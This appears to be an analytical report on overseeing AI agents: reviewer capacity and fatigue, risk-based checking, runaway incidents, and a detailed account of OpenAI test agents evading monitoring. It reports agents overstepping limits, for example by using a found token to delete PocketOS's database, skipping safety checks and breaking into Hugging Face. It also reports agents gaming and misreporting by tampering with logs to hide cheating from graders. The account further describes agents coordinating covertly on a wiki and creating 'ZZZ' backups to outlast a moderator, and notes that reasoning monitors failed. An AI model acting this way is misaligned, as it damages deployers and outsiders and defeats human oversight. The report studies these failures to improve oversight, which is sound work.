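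If a human check costs $3, an action worth $1 to a firm is profitable when nobody checks it and loses money when somebody does. As agents get cheaper, many of the additional actions that become worth taking will be worth less than the cost of checking them. Checking can still save money when mistakes are expensive. If one action in a thousand is harmful and the reviewer catches every one, a $3 check is worthwhile when the average harmful action would cost the firm more than $3,000.

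Catalini and colleagues call the difference between what agents can do and what people have the resources to verify the "measurability gap", and expect it to widen. They argue that this gap explains why chat, images and short pieces of code were the first AI products to become popular, since people can check these in seconds. They expect competition to lead firms to deploy agents for longer and riskier tasks even without enough checking.

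The paper also predicts that the supply of good reviewers will shrink. People learn to judge work by doing its routine parts, and firms are giving those parts to AI. The decline would take years to show up, and it might not happen if people can learn by practising on simulated cases, as the paper suggests.

### Oversight saturation

Reid and colleagues use the term *oversight saturation* for what happens when agents act faster and at greater scale than people can review. Reviewers still approve actions, but they start to trust the agent too readily, tire of the repeated requests and eventually stop paying attention. Reid and colleagues warn that this can go on for a long time before any particular failure gets through.

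A shortage of review can be hard to see, in part because hurried reviewers can keep the queue short. A person who spends 15 seconds on each action instead of 90 clears 240 an hour instead of 40, so a manager who looks only at the backlog would see an improvement. Bartolucci and Vivo's model offers a way to estimate how many more errors the faster review misses. In the model, errors become harder to find as a check goes on, and review cannot catch some of them at all. Suppose that 10% of actions contain an error, that a tenth of those errors are impossible to catch, and that each minute of review finds about 63% of the catchable errors that remain. Then 3% of actions still contain an error after 90 seconds of review, compared with 8% after 15 seconds.

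Sending more actions to a tired reviewer can let more dangerous ones through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable after a certain number of checks. When that number was 25, 57% of dangerous actions got through if the system sent every action for review, compared with 42% if it sent only 64% of all actions. Turan assumed how quickly the reviewer would tire, so the simulation shows that the effect is possible but not how large it is in practice.

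Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum load for each reviewer based on the risk of the actions. To see whether reviewers are coping, a firm would track how long they spend on each request, how often they overrule the agent and how long requests have been waiting. It would also add known errors to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. When the load is too high, the firm would slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. The first two options give up some of the speed that the firm bought the agents for.

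### Checking only the risky actions

The weakest assumption in most of the calculations so far is that every action needs a check. Many actions only read information or make changes that are easy to reverse. If only the other actions need human review, the workload could be small.

Anthropic's data support this. The company had its Claude model classify 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But reads make up a smaller share of the total than they once did. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) studied public tools that connect agents to other software. Tools that can change something rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of them supported medium-stakes work such as editing files, though tools for financial transactions were growing fast. Stein estimated use from downloads, so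 the figures don't measure how often agents called the tools.

The table applies these shares to the firm with 50 agents. It includes a column for 10-minute checks because risky actions may deserve more thought.

| Actions sent to a person | Share | Reviewers at 1.5 minutes a check | Reviewers at 10 minutes a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 50 | 333 |
| Those using tools that can change something | 65% | 33 | 217 |
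| Irreversible ones | 0.8% | 0.4 | 2.7 |

Checking only the irreversible actions cuts the load by a factor of 125. One person could do it in less than half their time, or three people could do it much more carefully. For a firm of this size, the objection largely succeeds. Checking fewer actions can also make the checks more effective. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment on covert misbehaviour by agents. Sending people selected cases improved detection by about 15% over blanket oversight, at the same rate of false alarms, though this result comes from a single comparison.

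The saving depends on software sorting the actions correctly before they run. Suppose the software catches all 16 irreversible actions each hour but also flags 5% of the other 1,984. Reviewers then get about 115 requests an hour instead of 16, and the firm needs 2.9 reviewers instead of 0.4. A rule such as SARC's €50,000 threshold avoids false alarms because it only compares an amount with a fixed limit. But an agent could place ten orders of €49,000 without triggering it.

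Many actions have no such number, and people disagree about which of them are risky. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes and label 125 coding actions, most of them chosen to be difficult. The reviewers' agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The cautious reviewer would have held back 80 of the actions and the pragmatic one only 38, so the choice of policy alone could double the workload. An automatic scorer could catch every dangerous action in this set only by also sending nearly all the safe ones to a person. Ordinary work contains fewer hard cases, and human reviewers might agree more than the simulated ones did.

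Claude judged each call behind the 0.8% figure in isolation, so it could have missed a series of reversible changes that together do permanent harm. Many of the calls may also have come from tests. A reversible change is harmless only if someone notices any problem in time to undo the change. If an agent overwrites a file and the firm keeps backups for 30 days, someone has to find the mistake within those 30 days. Leaving reversible actions out of the approval queue therefore postpones some of the checking.

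Growth would eventually cancel out the reduction in reviewers. If the firm's actions increased fivefold three times and 0.8% were still irreversible, it would again need 50 reviewers for the irreversible ones alone. The number of people using Codex each week grew fivefold in the first half of 2026. The OpenClaw project may already have had too many irreversible actions for three people to review. If 0.8% of its 250,000 daily requests had led to irreversible actions, checking those 2,000 actions at 1.5 minutes each would have taken 50 hours a day, the work of more than six full-time reviewers.

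## How agent actions run away

Agents go wrong in several ways, from repeating a cheap action thousands of times to destroying something with a single command. Cases from 2026 show what starts each kind of runaway, what keeps it going and what ends it. Most of the accounts come from people who suffered the damage or from companies with something to sell, and outsiders can check few of the details.

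### Retry loops

When a tool fails, the model receives the error and often calls the tool again. Retrying makes sense if the fault is temporary. If an overloaded server answers half of all requests, for example, an agent needs two attempts on average. But if a record is corrupted, every attempt may fail, and the loop continues until the model stops retrying or something outside it intervenes.

A global financial-services company used an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger. The agent came across a corrupted null value (a damaged marker for missing data) and called a formatting tool to deal with the record. The tool failed, but the agent kept trying to force a correction. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 calls to software that charged for each one, costing about $50,000 in total. The agent could read and write to the company's billing databases, and the loop also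 disrupted live transactions.

The case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026) retells it in detail and stresses that nobody had attacked the agent. It was doing its assigned job and had no instructions on when to give up. Churchill does not explain who stopped it or how, and the company remains anonymous.

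The figures work out to about $3.30 a call and more than four calls a second. That rate is hard to reach if a model waits for each result before making its next request, so the agent may have made many calls at once or run a script that made them.

Sometimes the program around the model does the retrying. In *GPT-5.6*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a Codex user described a session with about 25,000 calls, 76 restarts and no result. The user concluded from the logs that the program could not keep a stable record of the task and kept retrying. Over a longer period, the logs showed about 9.31 billion tokens of traffic. The user first called these "billed tokens" but withdrew the phrase because 97.9% were repeats of text that OpenAI's systems had recently processed. Sellers discount such text, so a token count alone can make a runaway look more expensive than it was.

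### Agents that keep checking while they wait

Agents often have to wait for a test, a build or another agent to finish. An agent can end its turn and let the harness call the model again when something changes, or it can poll, which means checking repeatedly. Polling uses more computation because the model rereads the whole record of the task at each check, often when nothing has changed.

Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* measured how much usage this can consume. The software company was using Codex in "goal mode", which keeps an agent working towards a goal over many turns. The harness restarted the model 0.03 seconds after each turn and counted the agent as waiting only if the agent had just checked a running process. Only GPT-6 Astra had a tool for pausing by default, and the company was using a different model.

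One agent had nothing to do until its subagents finished, but the harness restarted it 173 times in 48 minutes, or about once every 17 seconds. The model reread between 120,000 and 470,000 tokens each time, for a total of 21 million to 81 million. The restarts ended when the model's provider refused more requests.

Relux Works also looked at 3,808 of its sessions from July to September 2026. The 52 sessions in goal mode used half of all input tokens, about 70 times as many per session as the others. Waiting can't explain the whole difference, because people probably choose goal mode for longer jobs. The company linked its explanation to Codex's public source code but did not publish the session logs.

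These checks did no lasting damage, but they used up the company's allowance. Over the summer, a $200 account reached its weekly limit 15 times, typically about 23 hours into the week.

### Subagents that multiply

In *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens*, the software blogger rulestack describes a single prompt that kept an agent and its subagents running for 23 hours. Twenty-two long-lived subagents used 2.34 billion of those tokens, an average of 106 million each.

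The subagents could have used that many tokens even while working slowly. If each pass adds 2,000 tokens to the record, as in the earlier example, a subagent reads 106 million tokens in about 326 passes. Over 23 hours, that is about one pass every four minutes. If fresh subagents had split those 326 passes, each stopping after 20, they would have read only about 7 million tokens in total, because each would have started with an empty record. Real harnesses shorten long records, so these figures are rough, but they show that a subagent's lifetime can matter more than the number of subagents.

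Whether the 23-hour run was a runaway action depends on what the deployer wanted, which a token count doesn't show. Subagents become harder to control when they can start subagents of their own. If each new agent starts three more, one agent becomes 121 after four rounds. Stopping only the original agent may leave the other 120 running, unless the harness stops them too.

### Destructive actions with too much access

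On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company.

The founder, Crane, published an account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes, when it found that some credentials did not match. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for a credential that would let it do so and found one, an access token, in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also worked for every other operation in the account, including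 deleting the storage that held customers' live data. The agent deleted that storage with one command, which according to Crane took nine seconds.

The agent had instructions from Cursor and project rules from PocketOS to avoid destructive commands. When Crane asked for an explanation, the model produced a list of rules it had broken, which Crane calls a confession. That list is weak evidence of why the deletion happened, because a model can generate a plausible explanation whether or not it is accurate. The command and the token are firmer evidence. The rule the model quoted was also about git, a tool for tracking changes to code, so taken literally, it would not have covered a command to Railway.

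Crane blamed Railway for giving every token full power. Abdelwahab, giving the company's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, wrote that Railway did offer tokens limited to one workspace or one project. But it had not made clear which kind a customer was creating, and the easiest way to create one gave it the most access. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent sent its command directly to Railway's systems, which deleted the volume at once.

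The backups seemed to disappear too. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume also deleted its backups, and the latest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway then recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane's 27 April announcement and describes the recovery as apparently complete. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps off-site copies for disasters and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, but doesn't say which copy Railway used.

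PocketOS could not have counted on this. A Railway employee told another customer in a support forum thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), that such deletions were immediate and permanent. That customer had lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to commands that programs send.

The OECD incident monitor's entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. The duration may come from Crane's post, where Crane wrote that Railway had given no firm answer about recovery after more than 30 hours. PocketOS's customers were already working again from the old backup by then.

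Agents have also deleted files without using a stray credential. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, who investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. Most commonly, the agent tried to create a temporary folder by changing the setting that programs use to find a user's home folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. Most of these users had given Codex full access to their machines and turned off the sandbox, which confines an agent to part of the computer.

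### Requests that widen

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an internal log of cases in which agents went beyond what their users wanted. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of changes to a program, which programmers keep on their own machines or on a server they share with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user might have meant only the branches on their own machine.

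Each step follows easily from the one before, but together they turn a vague request into a deletion that could affect the whole team. The company adapted several other examples from the same log.

| What started it | What the agent did | What nobody had settled |
|---|---|---|
| A request to "cancel my job" | Searched a shared computing cluster and tried to delete the job with the closest name | Which job the user meant, and who owned the one it found |
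| A login error during a task | Searched settings and files for other credentials | Whether it could use credentials meant for other work |
| A failed check before releasing software | Ran the command again with an option to skip the check | Whether skipping it could harm systems that others relied on |
| A script that needed debugging | Prepared to post the script to an outside sharing service | Whether the script was confidential |

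The log also includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and one that tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic chose these examples to illustrate what its automated reviewer should block, so they are better evidence of what agents attempt than of how much damage they do.

Two of the examples began with vague wording and two with an obstacle. Alexis (2026) identifies similar conditions in *Why AI agents go rogue*, written after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed security incidents involving their models. These conditions are vague instructions, unclear permissions and no safe way to stop at an obstacle. The PocketOS agent faced the last two. It ran into a credential problem, searched for a way past it and found a token it could use to do so.

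An obstacle can lead an agent to go beyond its task even when the request was clear. If a user asks an agent to release a program and a safety check fails, the agent can finish by fixing the problem or by bypassing the check. Fixing the problem may take hours, while bypassing the check may take one command. Unless the model's training or the harness favours stopping, the agent may treat the bypass as a reasonable next step.

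### Agents that set each other off

One agent's output can be another's input, so a mistake can pass between them. In Anthropic's software, a subagent receives its instructions from the agent that started it, in the place where a user's request would normally appear. If the main agent misreads "clean up old branches" and tells a subagent to delete 40 named branches from the server, the subagent has no sign that the user never asked for this. Anthropic therefore checks the instructions before they reach the subagent, while it can still compare them with the user's own words.

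Agents can also trigger each other's actions in a loop. Suppose one agent opens a support ticket for every unanswered email, and another sends an email about every open ticket. If each message leads to an average of r more, and r is below 1, the expected total is 1 ÷ (1 − r) messages, including the first. The total is 2 when r is 0.5 and 10 when r is 0.9. When r is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit. Each agent may be working as its deployer intended, so a check on either one alone could miss the problem.

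Well-documented cases of separate agents doing this are scarce. Such cases may be rare, or the records may be hard to connect when the agents belong to different firms. A related case in late June 2026 involved several parts of one product, Codex. Users found their allowances draining while they did nothing, and some lost a full allowance after a single message. According to the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网's *Codex额度异常消耗致48小时内两次重置，OpenAI修复并发放重置卡* (2026), OpenAI found that automatic code reviews were running too often, the software was splitting tasks into unnecessary subtasks, and background work kept retrying. Errors in the usage figures made the drain harder to interpret.

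In some situations, these faults compounded one another's effects. More subtasks could also have created more work to review and more failures to retry, but the article doesn't show that one fault triggered another. OpenAI reversed the changes that caused the problem and reset users' allowances twice within 48 hours.

### Four causes of dangerous actions

Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

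1. **Overeagerness.** The agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a credential it happens to find.
2. **Honest mistakes.** The agent misjudges what an action will affect, for example by treating a shared resource as a test copy.
3. **Planted instructions.** Text in a file, web page or tool result redirects the agent towards an attacker's goal. Engineers call this prompt injection.
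4. **A misaligned model.** The model pursues a goal of its own.

The home-folder deletions were honest mistakes, while the searches for other credentials and the skipped safety check were overeagerness. PocketOS's case has features of both. The agent used a credential it had found to make a deletion nobody had requested, and it apparently misjudged which data the deletion would affect. The two are also hard to separate in Anthropic's log, where the company classes the branch deletion as overeagerness but says it came from a misinterpreted instruction.

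A deployer's choice of remedy depends on whether the agent made an honest mistake. Clear labels on shared and live resources could prevent some of these mistakes, but they would do less to stop an agent that knows a resource is shared and changes it anyway.

Attackers do use planted instructions, though none of the detailed cases involved them. Mandiant responded to real incidents in March 2026 in which attackers manipulated coding assistants this way. Pogorelec (2026), in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, also describes a Mandiant test in which testers persuaded a company's assistant to copy private code to an outside account, using permissions it already had. The result of an attack can look like an ordinary runaway. Tech Times' *AI Agents Can Be Tricked Into Burning Cash* (2026) reports a study in which attackers set off chains of tool calls that raised the cost of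 a query by up to 658 times, while the agent still completed the task.

A misaligned model isn't needed to explain any of these cases either. Anthropic wrote that it was not seeing such behaviour in practice, but it wrote this when Claude Opus 4.6 was a recent model.

The list leaves out faults in the software around the model. In the polling case, the model did what the harness required and had no tool for pausing. The drain on Codex users' allowances also came largely from faulty software. The accounting agent fits the list only loosely. It was overeager in that it kept trying too long, but the same model would have produced a different result in a harness that limited repeated failures.

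### Speed, access or a missing stop

One way to identify what caused the damage is to change one part of each case and consider what would have happened. The table assumes that people would still have noticed the problem when they did.

| Case | If the agent had been ten times slower | If it had had less access | If something had made it stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting agent | About 1,500 calls and $5,000 | No disruption to billing data, but still a large bill | A few failed attempts |
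| Polling agent | About 17 restarts | Little difference | One pass when the subagents finished |
| PocketOS | Same deletion | No deletion with a token limited to web addresses | A chance to refuse or undo the deletion |
| Home folders | Same deletion | Folder safe inside a sandbox | A chance to refuse the command |
| Branches on the server | Same deletion | Command refused by the server | A question to the user |

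Speed mattered most in the loops, where the damage came from repetition. The OpenClaw agents made about one request every 34 seconds. At that pace, 15,000 calls would have taken nearly six days, and someone at the company might have noticed well before the bill reached $50,000. Each deletion took a single command, so a slower agent would have done the same damage slightly later.

Volume still affects how often deletions happen. If one action in a million destroys something important, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would do so about once every three years on average. A project as busy as OpenClaw would do so every four days.

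How much harm each agent could do depended on its access. The polling agent used many tokens, but its checks only read information. The accounting agent could also write to billing data, so its loop interfered with customers' transactions. At PocketOS, the agent's task did not require access to live data, but the agent gained it through the access token in an unrelated file. A deployer who checked only the permissions granted for the task would have missed that access.

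A stop would have helped in every case, but this judgment is partly hindsight, because once people know which action went wrong, they can nearly always describe a check that would have caught it. Stops also have drawbacks. An agent that must give up after three failures will abandon some jobs that would have succeeded on the fourth try, and one that asks before every deletion will interrupt people over scratch files. A spending cap could have limited the accounting agent's bill, but it would not have prevented the single command at PocketOS.

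Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, and suggests making the user type the volume's name or approve the deletion by text message. A text message could work if the agent has no access to the user's phone, but typing the name would not, because an agent that can find the volume can usually read its name.

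## How agents come to act without being watched

People can stop an agent only if someone notices that something is wrong. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agents were responsible, although it had records of what they did and some of its staff had seen warning signs in May.

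Agents go unwatched in four ways:

1. The organisation doesn't know that the agent exists.
2. It knows about the agent but has no usable record of what the agent does.
3. It has records, but nobody reads them in time.
4. Someone sees a warning but doesn't act on it.

If someone ignores a warning about an agent, the agent is still monitored, strictly speaking, because a person or system examined its actions in time to intervene. But the agent continues as it would have without monitoring.

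### Agents missing from the list

Suppose a salesperson pays $20 a month for a personal agent and connects it to a work email account. The agent sends messages through that account, so the employer's records show them as the salesperson's own. The company that sells the agent keeps the history of what it did, and the subscription never appears in the employer's financial records. If the agent sends a contract to the wrong customer, the employer may never learn that an agent was involved.

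Staff may use personal accounts because their employer offers no agent, offers a worse one or takes months to approve a new tool. A ban doesn't remove these reasons, and it may make people less willing to admit what they use.

An organisation can also lose track of agents it once knew about. If a programmer schedules an agent to run every night and then leaves the company, the schedule and the agent's access token may keep working. Subagents may never appear on the organisation's list if it covers only agents that people started.

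A firm can search for unlisted agents by checking which applications its staff have connected to their accounts, which access tokens nobody claims, and which computers exchange data with AI companies. But an agent that runs on an employee's home computer and logs in with the employee's password could still look like the employee.

Outsiders can find it even harder to tell whose agent they are dealing with. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. On most of the newly found sites, the volunteers could read the agents' posts but could not tell who was running the agents. Many of these finds have not been independently confirmed.

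### Agents without a usable record

Some harnesses save only an agent's final message, and some organisations delete detailed records after a few days. Other records are complete but don't identify who acted. At OpenAI, many research agents shared one credential for an internal service that supplied software packages, so it would have been impossible to distinguish them in a log that identified users only by their credentials.

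An agent may also try to alter the record of its actions. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from an automatic grader. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. But according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. This access doesn't show that they interfered with the sensors, but it is a reason to keep agents from reaching the systems that record their actions.

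Records can also become less useful when the model changes. Monitors often read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI found in tests that the reasoning of its Astra model revealed substantially less about potential misbehaviour than that of its predecessor (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). Even with an equally complete log of Astra's actions, investigators would have less evidence of why the model took them.

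### Records nobody reads

If someone starts an agent at six in the evening and it takes 40 actions an hour, it will have taken 600 before anyone reads the record at nine the next morning. The problem is worse if the user has turned off approval requests, because the agent then doesn't have to wait for anyone.

Long runs also give agents more time to go wrong. In OpenAI's security tests, agents that used more reasoning were more likely to probe the limits of their environment and to join an unauthorised message board. In a separate post on long-running models, OpenAI describes a model that keeps trying over a long period, and warns that this persistence can expose security weaknesses. The extra unattended hours are therefore probably riskier, on average, than the first ones.

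Automated monitors can read records much faster than people can, but they help only where a company runs them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that before July, the company used models to monitor the reasoning in many of its most advanced training runs and in a large majority of its staff's use of coding agents. It did not run these monitors on the evaluations that led to the break-in. OpenAI had also switched off some of the usual safeguards in those evaluations to measure what the models could do, so the monitoring was missing where the agents had the fewest other restrictions.

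### Warnings nobody acts on

A person who sees a warning may think it is harmless, assume somebody else is handling it, or lack the authority to stop the agent. People who have seen many false alarms are more likely to think a warning is harmless. If 99 out of 100 alerts are harmless, a responder who dismisses every alert will be right 99% of the time.

Knowledge can also be split between teams. A security engineer may recognise unusual network traffic but not know that a model should never have produced it. A researcher may notice the model's odd behaviour but consider it an interesting finding rather than an emergency. Each could make a reasonable decision with the facts they have and still leave a dangerous agent running.

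### Measuring how much an organisation can see

To stop a harmful action, an organisation has to succeed at all four steps:

share stopped = share by known agents × share of those recorded × share of those read in time × share of those acted on

If each share is 90%, the organisation stops about 66% of harmful actions. If it reads only 10% of the records in time and the other shares stay at 90%, it stops about 7%. Recording every action would raise that 7% to only 8%, while reading half the records in time would raise it to 36%.

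Surveys that ask whether a company "monitors its agents" can be misleading. A manager might say yes because the company keeps logs, even if nobody reads them. Managers may also overstate how much they see because they can't count agents they don't know about. A company that sells monitoring tools, by contrast, has an interest in finding that its customers see too little. It would be more informative to ask what share of its agents a company has listed, what share of their actions a person or program checks before any harm is done, and how long a response to a test alert takes. A company can check the first answer by comparing its list with the access tokens in use.

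### What OpenAI noticed, and when

ExploitGym, the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in, tests whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without open internet access, but agents left notes for one another on the internal package service. Agents running an internal research model, never intended for release, carried out most of what followed, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

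In a separate incident, agents working on web research tasks exchanged messages on DSEwiki, a German-language wiki about programming. The timeline combines OpenAI's account of the internal events with two accounts of the wiki, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) and Willison's *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026).

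| Date in 2026 | What someone noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | In early July, the leaders handling a related incident still didn't know about the message board |
| 2 June | A moderator of the German wiki found the agents' posts | The moderator removed posts, but agents kept adding more |
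| 21 June | People using OpenAI's office network visited the wiki | The agents' edits stopped the next day, apart from a brief return on 1–2 July |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual activity, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After the package service failed, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and began a rebuild; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
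| 11–13 July | Nobody at OpenAI noticed its agents breaking into Hugging Face | The agents continued |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a security breach | The next day, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | Investigators linked it to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI went public on 21 July |
| 4 September | Outside researchers published their findings about the wiki | OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the incident |
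| 26 September | OpenAI's review of older records had found many more cases | By this date, it had notified more than 100 organisations |

OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let the run continue is the clearest example of an unheeded warning. The responders knew which evaluation was involved and that the agents were using the package service as a message board and to move through the network. Two weeks later, agents entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff thought the run was safe to continue.

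OpenAI responded much more strongly on 5 July, but it treated the problem mainly as a fault in the package service. It fixed the known weakness and reported it to the service's developer. The rebuild happened to erase the message board. But the evaluations restarted with the same model under the same reduced safeguards, and by 8 July agents had regained internet access and started another board.

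The break-in then moved too fast for a daily review to follow. In under 13 hours, agents went from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator-level control of several groups of servers. They eventually ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the research groups METR and Redwood Research later identified 1,200 agents that had sent 70,000 messages on the board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

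### Thousands of posts on a German wiki

DSEwiki had received about 20 edits in the decade before agents began posting there on 24 May. The agents eventually made about 17,000 posts under more than 3,700 names, including "OpenAIResearcher". They made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June alone. They exchanged answers to timed research questions and advice on getting around restrictions.

Anyone who checked the number of edits could have seen that something was wrong, and the moderator did. But the moderator could only delete pages, and the agents could keep making new ones. When agents noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they created backups whose names began with "ZZZ".

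The Nightingale collective, the researchers who uncovered the posts, think OpenAI's staff found the wiki in June and shut the agents down. The evidence is circumstantial but fairly strong, because visits from OpenAI's network came one day before the edits stopped. OpenAI did not say in its September statement when it had learned about the wiki.

If staff did know by 21 June, OpenAI had three related warnings within about five weeks: the sighting in late May, the wiki and the alert on 27 June. In each, agents were leaving messages for one another in places OpenAI had not intended. Any one might have looked like an odd experimental result, but someone who saw all three would have had good reason to stop the agents and look for more cases.

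Fortune (2026) reported that the collective soon found several more sites where agents, apparently OpenAI's, had posted messages and shared data. Outsiders could find this activity because the posts were public, but they could not have used the same method to find an agent that read private records or sent messages by email.

### Reading the records months later

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began searching its old records for other cases. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that the search covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses roughly 7,000 of Nvidia's advanced AI chips, and costs more than $500,000 a day. AI systems pick out possible cases, and human investigators examine the evidence.

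OpenAI calculated that one person reading 240 words a minute without a break would need about 66 million years to finish the records if they were all plain English text. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Reviewing Its Agents' Activity Costs Over $500,000 a Day* (2026) quotes the company's post giving this figure, by way of a Guardian report. Much of the data is probably not text that anyone would need to read, but even a thousandth of it would take one person 66,000 years.

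The daily cost of $500,000 works out to about $3 an hour for each chip, so it may cover only the computing and not the investigators' time. At that rate, a 90-day review would cost $45 million. OpenAI had said the work could take months, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026).

The affected organisations have also learned of incidents late. In June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines bypassed restrictions on a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The authorities heard about it in September. Agents also accessed non-public data about past bushfires on a New South Wales government website in June, but OpenAI discovered this only on 29 September and told the state government after a 48-hour review. By then the data had been exposed for at least three months, and the government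 had lost the chance to intervene during the access.

OpenAI notifies organisations even when it can't tell whether they meant the information to be public, so the count of more than 100 organisations is not a count of break-ins. It has found no other case as severe as the one at Hugging Face, but it expects to notify more organisations as the search continues. The total is therefore a better indication of how much activity went unread than of how much harm it did.

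### OpenAI's explanation and its critics

OpenAI says it failed to stop the agents sooner mainly because its reasoning monitors weren't running on the evaluations and its staff had no good system for passing on early warnings. It also says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

That estimate deserves some caution. OpenAI had improved the monitors' ability to catch the kinds of behaviour it found in the incident before testing them on it, so they might do less well on something new. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and nobody stopped the run on 27 June, when an alert came two weeks before the breach.

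OpenAI said it did not disclose the wiki incident because it had historically treated misaligned behaviour as a research question and reported it in research publications. It handled the Hugging Face break-in, which had compromised both companies' systems, as a security incident for that reason. It also argued that the industry had no standard for reporting misaligned behaviour and promised to publish its own framework.

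This explanation fits the way the warnings got lost inside the company. If staff think of an agent's unauthorised messages as research data, they may write them up for a later paper instead of calling someone who can stop the run. But it doesn't settle whether OpenAI withheld the information on purpose. Willison quotes a Reuters report in which unnamed insiders described resistance to a wider investigation, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged investigating the incident. Representative Pat Ryan said he and a colleague asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in whether it knew of similar cases, and it refused to answer.

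Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, doubts that voluntary disclosure is enough and wants the law to require companies to report such events. US senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to ask how the company had missed nearly 20,000 messages on public websites. He also asked why it had released Astra, a model it knew was harder to monitor, only weeks after the break-in.

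Other critics object to the limits on the outside investigation. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the events of 7–13 July and gave them a few days in its offices. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, argued that these terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. David Krueger of the University of Montreal pointed out that such groups depend on AI companies for access and have reason to stay on good terms with them. But METR thanked OpenAI for about 1,300 agent transcripts with the models' raw reasoning and called this an excellent precedent.

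The period the transcripts cover matters more than how many there are. It includes the break-in but not the sighting in May, the decision on 27 June, the response on 5 July or the alert that finally led OpenAI to its own agents. The outside investigators could therefore provide good evidence about what the agents did, but the public still depends mainly on OpenAI to say what its staff knew and why they didn't act.

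California has sued OpenAI, alleging that it lost control of agents more than 80 times and misled the public about its safety measures (Arntz, 2026, *OpenAI lost control of AI agents over 80 times, California alleges*). The number depends on what the state counts as a loss of control. A court may eventually uncover more about what happened.

### Giving each warning an owner

OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards, and some of their tasks may have been impossible, so the case is little evidence of how often an ordinary company's agents would do something similar. But the failures to read records and act on warnings did not depend on the agents' hacking skills, and few companies could spend $500,000 a day to find out what they had missed.

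OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors on all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The monitoring system aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

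On 27 June, the run continued because nobody decided that it had to stop. Under the new rule, a severe alert should stop a run unless someone can show that it is safe to continue. False alarms will therefore interrupt useful work, especially if the monitors are oversensitive.

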